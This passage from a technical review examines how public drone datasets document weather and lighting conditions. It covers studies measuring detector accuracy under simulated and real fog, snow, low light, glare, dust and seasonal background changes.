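Public drone datasets document rapid light change almost as poorly as dust. UAVDT comes closest, with 28 tracking sequences labelled for "illumination variation", but the label does not record how fast the light changed, so a slow sunset and a sudden shadow would get the same label.

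*FlyAwareV2* (2025) contains real and synthetic urban drone images, and its listed adverse conditions are rain, fog and night. *SimD3* (2026), a synthetic dataset for detecting drones, has a weather subset with fog and snow.

Dataset papers often include tables comparing other datasets, but these tables are less reliable than the original papers. Of the 16 earlier datasets that Rouhi and colleagues compare, they mark nine as having no variation in weather and four as having some. They also mark Anti-UAV as having no hidden or partly hidden drones, although Jiang and colleagues have a label for them. Feng and colleagues mark UAVDT as free of haze, although fog is one of its three weather labels. The comparison by Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk is consistent with the table above. Only two of the datasets they compare vary the weather, and both are synthetic; none of the seven real datasets does.

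### How labels for conditions work

The Aircraft Context Dataset has the most detailed condition labels of the real collections. Its annotators recorded the atmosphere (clear, fog, rain or snow), the lighting (sunny or diffuse) and the exposure (whether the object is well lit or has lost detail because the image was too bright or too dark). They also labeled the background, the level of blur or noise, and whether something hides at least 15% of the object. Steininger and colleagues call these labels meta-parameters because they describe the recording as well as the object.

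The labels let the team find gaps while they were still collecting data. When they saw that helicopters were scarce, they searched for more videos of them. They also reported that rain and snow were too rare to analyse. The scheme has no label for dust, night or glare. A label such as "sunny" does not show whether the sun is behind the camera or in front of it.

Steininger and colleagues used the labels to measure how conditions affect accuracy. They trained detectors on the existing mix of images, without changing the share of fog or snow. They then filtered the test images by one label at a time and compared the mean average precision (mAP) with the score on all test images. For manned aircraft, the detector's score for locating objects was 4.8 points lower in fog and 13.6 points lower in badly degraded images.

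The detector scored 7.9 points higher at locating drones in fog, although classifying the type of drone became harder. The paper nevertheless concludes that models can always be expected to do worse in fog. Fog may have helped by hiding trees and buildings in the background, since the detector also scored seven to nine points above average on drones against the sky. The result could also come from a small number of foggy images. Either way, a fog label alone is not enough to predict the effect on a detector. The team suggests adding more foggy images to the training data or repeating the existing ones more often, but did not test either.

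Smyers and colleagues trained one detector on 64,800 AVOIDDS images from four regions, with six types of cloud cover and times from 8 am to 5 pm. They trained a second on 6,944 images from Palo Alto only, with little cloud and no images after 3 pm. On the full range of test images, the first had an mAP of 0.866 and the second 0.764. The second detector did particularly badly in the late afternoon and in regions missing from its training data.

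This is reasonable evidence that variety helps, but the second detector was also trained on only about a ninth as many images. A third detector, trained on 6,944 images chosen at random from the full set, would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of dataset size. The second detector had slightly higher recall than the first (0.928 against 0.907) but much lower precision (0.884 against 0.997), so its weakness was false alarms. It also scored lower under clear skies, which it had trained on, than under broken cloud, which it had not (mAP 0.687 against 0.826).

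Simulator settings can also leave out ordinary conditions. AVOIDDS has plenty of low sun but no high sun, because every image is dated 1 January. On that date, the midday sun reaches only about 30 degrees above the horizon in Palo Alto, and less in the other three regions. Readers can't identify this gap from the stored time of day alone, but they can calculate the sun's height if they also know the date and place.

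### Conditions that are present but of little use

The simplest problem is that there are too few images. HazyDet has about 383,000 labelled vehicles, but only 5% of them are in real fog. Its real-fog test set contains 5,222 cars and 142 trucks, and only 26 of the trucks are small in the image. If a detector found half of those 26, the 95% margin of error on its recall would be roughly 19 percentage points, even if every truck counted as an independent trial.

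A large dataset can also come from a single place. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (Martin, Riseley and Ford, 2021) contains 55,521 images of one aircraft approaching one Australian airfield over two days in June 2020. The three sequences from the first day have cloud, and the twelve from the second have clear sky. If a detector did worse on the first day, the cause could be cloud or anything else that differed between the days. All eight sequences with several aircraft come from the clear day, so no sequence has both cloud and several aircraft. A pairwise coverage check would reveal this gap.

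The NASA dataset has a similar limit. All 30 flights took place at one test range in early 2024, over grass or a concrete path. An early detector trained on 1,442 of its images reached a recall of about 90%, but the images held back for testing came from the same range.

Sometimes a label such as "night" is accurate but too broad. Du and colleagues describe UAVDT's night scenes as having dim street lighting and hardly any texture. *All-Day Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2021) calls the night sequences in both UAVDT and VisDrone well lit, and introduces 135 sequences of its own, most of them darker. Both descriptions may be fair, since a lit street is darker than a street at noon but brighter than an unlit garden. A light reading for each video would have shown how dark the scenes were.

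Anti-UAV gives better evidence on darkness because it pairs visible-light and thermal cameras. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) reports low light in 37% of the dataset's sequences. The drone appears only in the thermal image in 4.6% of frames, and only in the visible-light image in 0.26%. Some of this difference may be because the visible-light camera could not pick up the drone in the dark, but the two cameras do not point in exactly the same direction, so the drone may also have left one camera's view. Jiang and colleagues took Anti-UAV's training and validation clips from the same videos, but used separate videos for testing.

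The DDOS dataset includes snow on the ground, snowfall and glare from wet roads, but it has no class for people. Training on it could help a drone avoid a fence in snow, but not check that a snowy yard is empty of people. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk, who made the dataset, left out lens flare and noise so that users could add them later.

Smoke is the nearest substitute for airborne dust. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022) presents images taken from drones and ground vehicles in artificial smoke, with measurements of haze density and the drone's altitude. Feng and colleagues count only 359 images in it and criticise its reliance on artificial smoke. Its density measurements are still a good model for a dust dataset, because they would let a tester plot recall against density instead of comparing "clear" images with "dusty" ones.

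### Why "not recorded" is worse than "absent"

If a dataset's documentation rules out snow, the delivery team can collect snowy images or forbid flights over snow, but if the documentation doesn't mention snow, the team cannot tell whether it has a coverage gap. VisDrone includes Daqing and Shenyang, two northern cities with snowy winters, so it may well contain snow. But without snow labels, nobody can count the snowy images, check that some are in the test set, or calculate recall on them separately.

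Labeling the conditions in existing datasets often takes little work. At ten seconds per image, one person could mark snow and night in all of VisDrone's still images in about 28 hours. Dust is harder to label because it can look like fog or smog in a photograph, so a team would need each image's time and place to check it against weather archives. LRDDv2 already includes the time of day. Slagel and colleagues plan to publish altitude, distance, camera angle and details of the person with the NASA images, but their list does not include weather or light.

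Authors tend to be more open about the gaps in older datasets than about those in their own. Feng and colleagues write that earlier drone collections came mostly from clear air, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) makes the same criticism of systems for spotting drones. Both groups have an interest in stressing a gap that their own work fills. What Steininger and colleagues admit about rain and snow is more persuasive because it counts against their own dataset. Smyers and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that they cover every real condition, and that the difference between simulated and real images needs more study.

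### What a dataset audit cannot show

An audit can show that a condition is missing, but only testing a detector in that condition can show how it affects performance. The effect is hard to guess. Some drones were easier to locate in fog, and the detectors that Du and colleagues tested on UAVDT did worse in daylight than at night, which they attribute to more vehicles and busier backgrounds by day.

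Gaps in public data don't show what private fleets have collected. A company that delivers through the winter may have thousands of images of snowy yards. Dust may be scarce even in a large private archive, because a fleet that stays on the ground in dusty weather collects no images of it. A company could show what its data covers without releasing any images by publishing how many it has for each condition in its operational design domain (ODD), and how many different sites and days they come from.

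## Experiments with simulated weather and light

Researchers can measure how a missing condition affects a detector without waiting for it to occur outdoors. They use software to add fog, snow, glare or darkness to clear images. This synthetic degradation leaves every object in place, so the original labels stay correct. It also lets a tester compare the same scene at ten strengths of fog, which would be nearly impossible outdoors. However, the altered images contain only the effects that somebody programmed.

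### How researchers alter the images

Fog is the best-understood case. Researchers usually apply the same formula as the driving dataset FogDrive to every pixel:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−β × d)

The transmission t is the share of the scene's light J that gets through a distance d of fog with density β, and A is the airlight, the brightness of the fog.

Suppose a coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the lawn behind it 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the airlight is 0.8. If a quarter of the light gets through, the coat has a brightness of 0.65 in the image and the lawn 0.70. Both are brighter, but the difference between them has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.05. At twice the distance, only a sixteenth of the light gets through and the difference is about 0.01.

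The formula needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which an ordinary photograph does not record. For a drone looking straight down at flat ground, a single distance for the whole image is a reasonable approximation. It doesn't work for a camera looking up at other drones, because one frame can contain both a nearby tree and open sky. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, used a neural network that estimates relative depth from a single image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, an October 2026 study led from the University of Amsterdam, used an artificial rule in which distance is greatest at the centre of the frame and shrinks towards the edges. The researchers acknowledge that this is not real depth. A drone's position in the frame explained less than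 1% of the variation in its apparent size, a rough indicator of distance.

Because of such choices, β values from different papers are not comparable. The lightest fog in the Amsterdam study has a β of 0.05, and the lightest in Pouladi and colleagues' has 0.4, yet the Amsterdam fog is much thicker. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, the Amsterdam fog lets through about 11% of the light at the centre, while Pouladi and colleagues' fog lets through 67% even at the farthest point. Transmission at the object is a better basis for comparing fog tests than words like "light" and "heavy".

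Software for other conditions is usually cruder. Automold, a free library used in two of the experiments below, simulates snow by multiplying the lightness of every pixel darker than a set threshold by 2.5. This turns dark ground pale, but it also brightens the dark coat of a person standing there. In real snow, the coat tends to look darker because the bright ground causes the camera to lower its exposure. Automold simulates sun flare by painting a bright disc and a row of translucent circles over the image, without changing the exposure of the rest.

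The NRTK toolkit simplifies conditions in similar ways. It has one haze function for mist, fog and snow, and it simulates glare with a sun-flare overlay, although its documentation says glare can also disturb automatic exposure. It can brighten or darken an image, but has no function for the switch to monochrome that some cameras make at night.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) models darkness more carefully. It converts the image back to approximate light levels, reduces the light, adds a blue tint and low-light sensor noise, and converts the result into an ordinary image. For dust, it uses the fog formula with brown airlight, uneven density and coarse grains near the lens. For glare off water, it adds saturated glints surrounded by a glow. The glare saturates 1.2%, 1.8% and 19% of the image at the three strengths, so the middle strength is barely worse than the weakest.

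### How much accuracy detectors lose

AegisBench is the closest of these tests to the delivery drone's task, because it tests how well detectors find people on the ground in images taken from drones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used two public collections, HERIDAL (high-altitude photographs of wilderness) and SARD (lower-altitude video of actors playing lost or injured people). They trained three detectors of different designs and tested them on nine simulated effects, each at three strengths. They set each detector's confidence threshold using clear images and kept it fixed, because an operator could not adjust it for each condition during a mission.

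Simulated rain reduced the detectors' recall on SARD by at most 11%. Low light had a much larger effect. The strongest setting leaves 4.5% of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk rather than night. At that level, none of the three detectors found anyone in either collection. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because mAP, which takes all thresholds into account, collapsed too.

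They then tested on 300 real drone images taken at night, a check that most simulation studies lack, and report finding only two of the 759 people in them. The real images differ from the training data in more than their light, but a result this close to zero is good evidence that the simulation correctly predicted failure.

When the detectors still found someone, the box was usually on the person. Their typical failure was to report nothing, which is the worst kind of error for a delivery drone because a dark yard with a person in it produces the same output as an empty one.

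AegisBench does not include snow. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) tested it in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, but their 100 images came from car dashcams and a general photo collection, not drones. They used Automold to strengthen each effect in steps of 2.5% until a detector's output changed, then averaged the strength at this first failure over the images. The averages for the four detectors ranged from 13% to 37% of full strength for snow, 50% to 84% for sun flare and 89% to 99% for darkening.

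Darkening hardly mattered in that experiment, although every detector in AegisBench failed in low light. Objects in road images are usually larger, and Automold darkens an image without adding the sensor noise that comes with real darkness. The snow result is also hard to interpret. The confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0% and 2.5% snow, then rose again as the snow setting increased. Pettersen and Zhu blame the software, and they are probably right. Even at its lowest snow setting, Automold brightens every pixel below about a third of full lightness, so the first step changes the image a lot. The percentages do not correspond to amounts of real snow, so a designer could not use "13% snow" as a limit in the operational design domain (ODD).

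The Amsterdam fog study has a similar problem with its scale. The researchers trained a detector on clear frames to spot drones from a ground camera, then tested it at ten fog levels. They used a strict form of mAP that also rewards tightly fitting boxes. The score fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.373 in the lightest fog and 0.022 in the heaviest. The team concludes that detectors lose most of their reliability in light to moderate fog, with the largest single drop when fog first appears.

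That conclusion is too strong. The first step raises β from 0 to 0.05, while each later step adds only 0.01. The first step therefore covers 36% of the total increase in β and accounts for 36% of the total loss. The team also ran a control with evenly spread fog. At the lightest level, which lets through roughly 36% of the light everywhere, the detector scored 0.492, or 87% of its score in clear air. The collapse at high density is convincing, but the experiment does not show that a thin mist is enough to cause it.

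### What retraining recovers

The Amsterdam team trained a second network on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. The table compares the two networks under four of the eleven test conditions and lists the share of light that gets through at the centre of a 1,920-pixel-wide frame.

| β | Light getting through | Clear-trained network | Fog-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear air) | 100% | 0.567 | 0.515 |
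| 0.05 | 11% | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.09 | 1.9% | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.022 | 0.093 |

At a β of 0.09, retraining recovers about two-thirds of the loss, but at 0.14 it recovers only 13%. In the heaviest fog, the whole range from black to white at the centre of the frame shrinks to about half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. More training images cannot undo this simulated sensor loss.

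Retraining lowered the score in clear air by about 9%. Much of the drop came from looser bounding boxes, since a more lenient mAP fell only from 0.956 to 0.938. But the retrained model also missed 10.4% of the drones in clear air, up from 8.1%. If a delivery service's drones had a similar increase in missed people, the increase would affect flights on every clear day, while retraining would help only on foggy days.

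Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) report comparable gains for rain and blur in *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection*, which also deals with cameras used to detect drones. They compared five detectors in simulated rain, sensor noise and motion blur, and YOLOv5, a widely used fast detector, coped best. Its mAP fell from 95.6 to 47.9 in torrential rain and to 21.9 in heavy blur, according to scores quoted in the Amsterdam study. Munir and colleagues then doubled the training set by adding an altered image for every clear one. This raised mAP by 35.4 points in the rain and 44.9 in the blur, recovering 74% and 61% of the losses.

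Both teams tested their retrained detectors on the same simulated effects they had used for training. The gains therefore show that a network can learn a particular simulator's fog or rain, but not that it will work in conditions missing from its training data.

AegisBench used a harder test, in which Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on milder levels of simulated low light and tested them on the strongest level, which they had held back from training. Recall rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19, so even the best detector missed about four people in five. Retraining also changed performance in other conditions, with losses that varied between detectors. It did not improve performance on real night images, although the simulated darkness had correctly predicted the detectors' failure there.

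Synthetic fog shows a similar gap between simulated and real images. In *Teaching in adverse scenes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt a detector for drone images to fog without labelling any foggy images. Their method uses two copies of the network. The "teacher" marks objects in foggy images, and the "student" learns from the teacher's more confident marks and from labelled clear images. The confidence threshold changes during training and differs between classes, so that rare classes such as buses are not filtered out. The student must also reconstruct deliberately hidden parts of the image, which encourages it to use the surroundings.

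Chen and colleagues' adaptation method raised the detector's mAP from 34.6% to 66.9% on the synthetic fog of the HazyDet dataset. With the same weights, the detector scored 37.7% on HazyDet's photographs of real haze, while four rival adaptation methods scored between 35.5% and 37.3%. Chen and colleagues do not give a real-haze score for the detector before adaptation, so it is unclear how much adaptation helped on real haze. They also show an example with both snow and fog in which every method missed the buses because they had snow on them, which training on fog does not prepare a detector to recognize.

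Unrealistic fog may not explain the whole gap, since detectors often do badly on a new collection of images whatever the weather. *SimD3* trained two drone detectors on a mix of its own synthetic images and real ones. They scored 0.88 and 0.95 on test images from the same sources, but only 0.19 and 0.22 on a different real collection. To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues would need clear images taken in the same places and with the same cameras as the real hazy ones.

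Pettersen and Zhu found that additional synthetic training improved robustness at first, with diminishing returns, but that overtraining reduced robustness.

### Restoring the image before detection

A team can also use a second network to remove the fog from each image before detection, without retraining the detector. Pouladi and colleagues compared this with retraining for cameras used to detect drones, mostly against the sky. They trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on clear images, foggy images or a mixture, and trained a restoration network on pairs of clear and foggy images. They then tracked drones in videos from a different collection.

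The tracking score is 1 minus the number of errors per real target, where errors are missed targets, false alarms and mix-ups between targets. A perfect tracker scores 1, and one that makes more errors than there are targets scores below 0. The table shows the published scores for one of the two trackers, averaged over the three detectors and four videos.

| Training images | Clear video | Heaviest fog | Heaviest fog, restored |
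|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half foggy | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All foggy | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Restoration helped the clear-trained detectors in 10 of 12 cases, but retraining helped more. Adding restoration to a fog-trained detector made tracking worse in 15 of 24 cases. A plausible explanation is that restoration works from the same pixels, so a detector that has learned to use them directly gains little from the extra step, and the restoration network can introduce false edges. In one case, a clear-trained detector's score in fog fell from 0 to −0.58 after restoration, which means more than 1.5 errors for every real target.

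A restored image can look convincing but be of little use to a detector. On another set of images, the restoration network's output for the heaviest fog scored 0.952 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the clear original. The network had trained on fog made with the same software as the test fog, so real fog would probably be harder for it. Restoration is still worth considering for a team that has bought a detector it cannot retrain. Pouladi and colleagues also suggest switching between detectors according to estimated visibility, which could avoid the loss of performance that fog training causes on clear days, if the estimate is reliable.

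The fog-trained detectors in this experiment did better than the clear-trained ones even on clear video, unlike the fog-trained detector in the Amsterdam study. Four videos are too few to establish whether fog training helps in clear conditions, and much of the difference comes from one difficult video in which the clear-trained detectors almost completely failed. Fog training may have helped here because the videos came from a different collection than the training images, so that any added variety in training was useful.

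### Simulated landings and taxi runs

Judging whether an aircraft would land safely takes more than a detector's score. Rasul, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation and Training for Perception DNN in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, simulated the full control loop for an air taxi with a camera under its body. A detector trained on about 4,000 satellite and aerial images of helipads finds the pad, and a controller steers towards it. The simulator draws a new camera image as the aircraft moves, so a detection error can lead to a worse view and further errors. A landing succeeds if the aircraft ends up within 4 metres of the centre horizontally and 1 metre vertically.

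The team varied the scale and brightness of the training images to find out how much variation gives the best landings. Testing each setting meant retraining the detector and simulating ten landings, so trying them all would have taken too long. They instead used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the success rate of untried settings from the results so far, tests one that looks promising or about which little is known, and then updates the estimate.

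In clear daylight, the success rate rose from 50% to 70% after 30 attempts. But when the researchers tried one of the best daytime settings at night, none of the landings succeeded. They repeated the search at night and at night in rain, and found a setting that gave 70% success on clear days and clear nights, and 50% at night in rain.

The improvement in daylight may be luck. If every setting had a true success rate of 50%, each would have a 17% chance of succeeding in at least seven of ten landings, and the chance that at least one of 30 settings would do that well is more than 99%. The failure at night is much stronger evidence, because a system with a true success rate of 50% would fail all ten landings only about one time in a thousand. Rasul and colleagues could have settled the daylight result by running a few hundred new landings with the chosen setting.

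*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, an older NASA and Boeing study by He, Yu and colleagues, tested a network on a simpler task, following the centre line of a runway using a camera on an aircraft's wing. The researchers altered the brightness and contrast of the images in a flight simulator, and their software concentrated the test runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. With poor settings, the aircraft usually veered left onto the grass.

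Another experiment placed a black square, ten pixels wide, on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions the square made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it caused large steering errors. A single test with dirt in a random place would probably have missed these errors.

The most useful result came from changing the time of day. The network had trained on images from 9 am, and its success rate stayed fairly high until about 1 pm, then dropped sharply. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the shadow of the aircraft's own wing, which by then fell on the runway in view of the camera. Because the simulator included the sun and the wing, the shadow appeared without anyone programming it as a hazard. A brightness filter on the 9 am images would not have produced it.

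### Effects that nobody programmed

The wing shadow suggests that simulating a whole scene can reveal more than altering finished images. But a scene simulator is limited to what its makers put in. If the simulated ground has no loose dust, the rotors cannot stir any up, and the delivery drone will always descend through clean air.

Small choices in the simulation can greatly change the result. At their strongest settings, AegisBench's smoke and dust reduce image contrast almost equally, and each lets through about a quarter of the light on average. Yet on SARD, one detector had a recall of 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. The dust differs from the smoke in its brown colour, its pattern of thick and thin patches, and its grains near the lens, but this comparison does not show which of these differences lowered recall. A team that simulated dust with a general haze function would leave out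 all three and could easily overestimate how well its detector works in dust.

AegisBench sets the length of its motion blur as a fraction of the image size, which gives 100 pixels in HERIDAL and 16 in SARD. Most people in the two collections are broadly similar in size in pixels, so the blur is about six times as long relative to a person in HERIDAL, which can make comparisons between the collections misleading. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point this out and do not attribute the differences between the collections to altitude alone.

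Munir and colleagues excluded dirt and raindrops on the lens because a wiper could remove them. That is reasonable for a fixed camera with a wiper, but a drone without one needs to be tested with dirt and raindrops, especially given He and colleagues' result with the black square.

A simulated failure is more informative than a simulated pass. If a detector fails in simulated dust, the team has good reason to collect real dusty images or keep the drone on the ground, whereas a pass may only mean that the simulation lacks the effect that would have caused a failure. The team can look for the cause of a failure by removing the simulated effects one at a time. If recall recovers without the grains near the lens, for example, the next step is to fly a camera through real dust and check whether such grains appear in the images.

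## Field measurements in real glare, dust, snow and changing seasons

Field tests capture how light and weather affect images, including effects that no simulator contains, but testers cannot fully control the conditions. They cannot film the same yard at the same moment with and without snow, so a lower score in snow may be partly due to other changes between the recordings.

### Glare from solar panels

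Solar panels suit the study of glare because they are large sheets of glass at a known angle. Vourkos, Christoforou and colleagues flew a small commercial drone over a solar park in Cyprus to find out how camera angle and time of day affect fault detection (*Optimal Aerial Imaging Parameters for UAV-Based Inspection and Maintenance of Photovoltaic Installations*, 2025). They trained one detector on 24,000 colour images labelled for dusty and clean panels, and another on 14,000 thermal images labelled for overheated parts, failed cells and bird droppings. Both sets of images came from several solar parks and different times of day.

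The team flew each of 21 flight configurations in the morning, at midday, in the afternoon and in the early evening, for a total of 84 flights. The drone flew at heights from 2 to 12 metres with the camera tilted between 10° and 90° below the horizontal. In a few configurations, the team also changed the speed or turned the camera 45° to one side. They inspected 60 panels by hand to establish the correct answers.

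At midday, with the camera tilted 60° or more, the thermal detector misclassified the sun's reflection as failed cells. The panels faced south at an angle of 25°, and at 13:30 the sun was 75° above the horizon, so they reflected sunlight towards the south at about 54° above the horizontal. A camera south of the panels with a 60° tilt therefore points almost straight at the reflection.

Vourkos and colleagues give an example of these false detections but do not count them. They report that precision exceeded 85% for nearly all detections, which still allows a fair number of errors. The recall figures may also include some errors. At midday, at a height of 4 metres and a 45° tilt, the published recall for partly failed cells is 1.08, or 28 detections for 26 faults. At least two of those detections must be false alarms or duplicates.

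The colour images show how much the camera angle can matter. The table gives the percentage of dusty panels the detector found in seven of the configurations, all with the camera facing straight ahead.

| Height and camera tilt | Morning | Midday | Afternoon | Early evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m, 30° | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 m, 30° | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 m, 90° | 100 | 73 | 98 | 78 |
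| 8 m, 30° | 95 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| 8 m, 45° | 53 | 17 | 85 | 100 |
| 12 m, 30° | 95 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| 12 m, 45° | 32 | 90 | 22 | 92 |

With the camera facing straight ahead and tilted 10° or 30°, the detector found at least 95% of the dusty panels on every flight. At 45° or steeper, the share ranged from 17% to 100%, with no regular pattern. At midday, for example, the 45° tilt failed at 8 metres but mostly worked at 12. There was only one flight for each combination, so the results don't separate the effect of glare from other differences between flights. The high figures are also weak evidence of accuracy, because 57 of the 60 panels were dusty and a detector that labelled every panel dusty would have found all 57.

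Turning the camera sideways also affected detection. On afternoon flights at 8 metres with a 30° tilt, the detector found 75% of the dusty panels with the camera turned one way and all of them with it turned the other. Vourkos and colleagues attribute such losses to glare and recommend keeping the sun behind the drone. The advice is sensible, but on the morning flight they give as a good example, the detector found 93% of the dusty panels, and it found all of them on the flight with the camera turned the opposite way.

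In the early evening, the thermal detector found no failed cells on any of the 21 flights. The sun was by then behind the panels, which were probably producing too little current to heat the failed cells. If so, the faults were not visible in the thermal images, and more training images would not have helped.

The midday reflections are harder to classify. The training images covered different times of day, so an audit by hour would have found no gap, but an audit by the angle between the camera and the sun's reflection might have found one. The drone could also calculate that angle in flight from the time, its position and its heading, and use it to avoid the worst glare.

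### Sun glint and reflections on water

On level water, the sun's reflection appears as far below the horizon as the sun is above it. A camera pointing straight down with an 85° field of view therefore captures the reflection only when the sun is higher than about 48°. Waves spread the glint over a much wider area, because tilting the surface by 10° moves the reflection by 20°. High sun may be a bigger problem than low sun for a delivery drone looking down at a wet driveway or a swimming pool, and the reverse applies to a camera pointing forward.

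People who search for swimmers with drones have long listed glint as a difficulty. *SeaDronesSee* (2021), a dataset of people and boats in open water, mentions reflective regions as a possible cause of false alarms and missed people. According to *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022), the best detector on that dataset reached an mAP of 36%, compared with over 60% on a standard collection of everyday photographs. The report gives sun reflections as one reason, along with varying altitudes, viewing angles and small objects. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection in Maritime Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (2023), a review, also lists severe glare as a difficulty, along with whitecaps and ships' wakes. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of glint.

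Cameras on boats provide a cleaner measurement. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (2015) compared three methods in extreme conditions and counted false alarms twice, first ignoring those caused by glitter and then including them. Including them raised the average count from about 0.01 to more than 0.9 for two of the methods, and from zero to 0.13 for the third. The images were the same in both counts, so glitter must have caused nearly all the false alarms. The methods are old and a boat's camera sits close to the water, so the figures don't apply to a modern detector on a drone.

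There are several ways to reject glint, and each has a weakness:

- **Comparing frames.** Glints often vanish between one frame and the next, while real objects remain. But *Unidentified Floating Object detection in maritime environment using dictionary learning* (2020) notes that at a high frame rate they last long enough to pass this test. It suggests a polarising lens as an alternative.
- **Comparing two cameras.** In *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation* (2018), checking detections with a second camera removed false ones caused by glitter and raised a combined score for precision and recall by about 77%. This requires a second camera and enough distance between the two.
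- **Calculating the sun's position.** The 2015 boat study proposes using a compass, motion sensors and a model of the sun's position to identify large bright patches as glitter. A drone already carries the necessary sensors, but a person inside such a patch may still be invisible.

Calm water causes a different error by producing a mirror image of the object. To measure the effect, Yalcin and Ekenel (2024), in *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection*, collected 152 real photographs of boats with strong reflections and used software to paint the reflections out. Seven of their eight detectors then scored between 1.2 and 9.6 mAP points higher. With the reflections present, the detectors had marked some mirror images as boats and drawn some boxes around both a boat and its reflection.

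The strongest detector scored 1.8 points lower after the reflections were removed, even though it produced 12% fewer false alarms. Yalcin and Ekenel suspect that the painting software caused the drop, because it sometimes extended a boat's hull downwards and made the correct box look too small. Evidently, removing a condition by computer can leave artefacts, as adding one can.

They also wrote a filter for reflections, which lie below their boats. It slides each box upwards and discards the box if the detector's confidence is higher there. The filter removed 35% of the strongest detector's false alarms and 1.7% of its correct detections. Most of the detector's false alarms had low confidence, so an ordinary confidence threshold of 0.3 reduced them from 14,120 to 344, but it lost 11% of the correct detections. The filter would need changing for a drone looking straight down, because a reflection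 would not always appear below the object in the image.

### Airborne dust

In Vourkos and colleagues' study, the detector had to find dust on the panels. The air between the camera and the panels was clear, so the results don't show what happens when a drone flies through dust.

Helicopter crews call it brownout when air from the rotors lifts so much loose soil that they cannot see the ground. A drone landing on dry soil can create a smaller version. The height at which a pilot loses sight of the ground is a poor guide to a detector's recall, because a detector may fail while a person can still make out the scene. The building-site tests in *Autoware in Construction* involved real dust, but they concerned lidar. Of the nine main public drone datasets compared earlier, none documents airborne dust.

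The team could run a useful trial with simple equipment. They could place dummies and a black-and-white board on loose soil and hover a drone above them at several heights. With the camera's exposure fixed, if the black and white squares differ by 100 brightness levels in clear air and by 25 in dust, the transmission t in the haze formula is about 0.25. The team could then plot recall against t and compare the curve with one from simulated dust at the same transmission. A difference between the curves would suggest that the simulation lacks something, such as coarse grains near the lens.

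### Seasons and backgrounds

Glare usually spoils part of an image from some directions, while a change of season alters the background of every image. When snow covers a neighbourhood or its lawns turn brown, the background changes at every address the delivery drone visits, often for weeks. The errors then no longer average out between flights, and all the drones in the fleet that use the same detector have the same weakness on the same day.

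Backgrounds also matter because they fill most of an image. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 places in each frame and wrongly reports a person in one place out of a million, which averages one false alarm per 100 frames. If a new season raises the error rate to one in 10,000, false alarms rise to an average of one per frame, although the detector is still right about 99.99% of the places.

In a field test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a detector performed far worse over new ground, even without a change of season. *Developing Modular Autonomous Capabilities for sUAS Operations* (Quigley, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone built to chase other drones. The team trained its detector on footage from one site in Massachusetts, mostly of a single type of drone above sunny grass. Average precision (mAP for a single class) was 82% on validation footage but 12% on the final test flight,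 at a small airport with sandy patches and tarmac. Recall fell from 82% to 21%.

Quigley and colleagues concluded that the detector was overfitted to sunny, grassy fields, and noticed that it did poorly above sand. The final flight lasted less than six minutes, so we can't tell from it how much of the drop in performance came from sand rather than other differences between the sites. Their full collection held about 267,000 images, but even a large collection doesn't ensure that a detector will work in new places if nearly all the backgrounds are alike.

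Dadboud, Azad and colleagues (2024) examined backgrounds more systematically in *DrIFT*, which also concerns detecting drones. They marked the sky, trees and ground in their test images so that they could score each background separately. In the table below, the results on real footage come from winter scenes filmed from the ground, and the results for other seasons come from a simulator. Scores are average precision, from 0 to 100. Both detectors were trained only on winter images taken from the ground with a sky background.

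| Training images | Test images | All | Sky | Trees | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real winter, from the ground | 34.4 | 73.7 | 0.5 | 29.0 |
| Simulated | Real winter, from the ground | 3.2 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Simulated | Simulated winter, from the ground | 40.7 | 67.1 | 0.2 | 54.7 |
| Simulated | Simulated winter, from the air | 12.7 | 35.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Simulated | Simulated autumn, from the air | 41.5 | 81.0 | 10.8 | 32.9 |
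| Simulated | Simulated summer, from the air | 51.5 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 15.3 |

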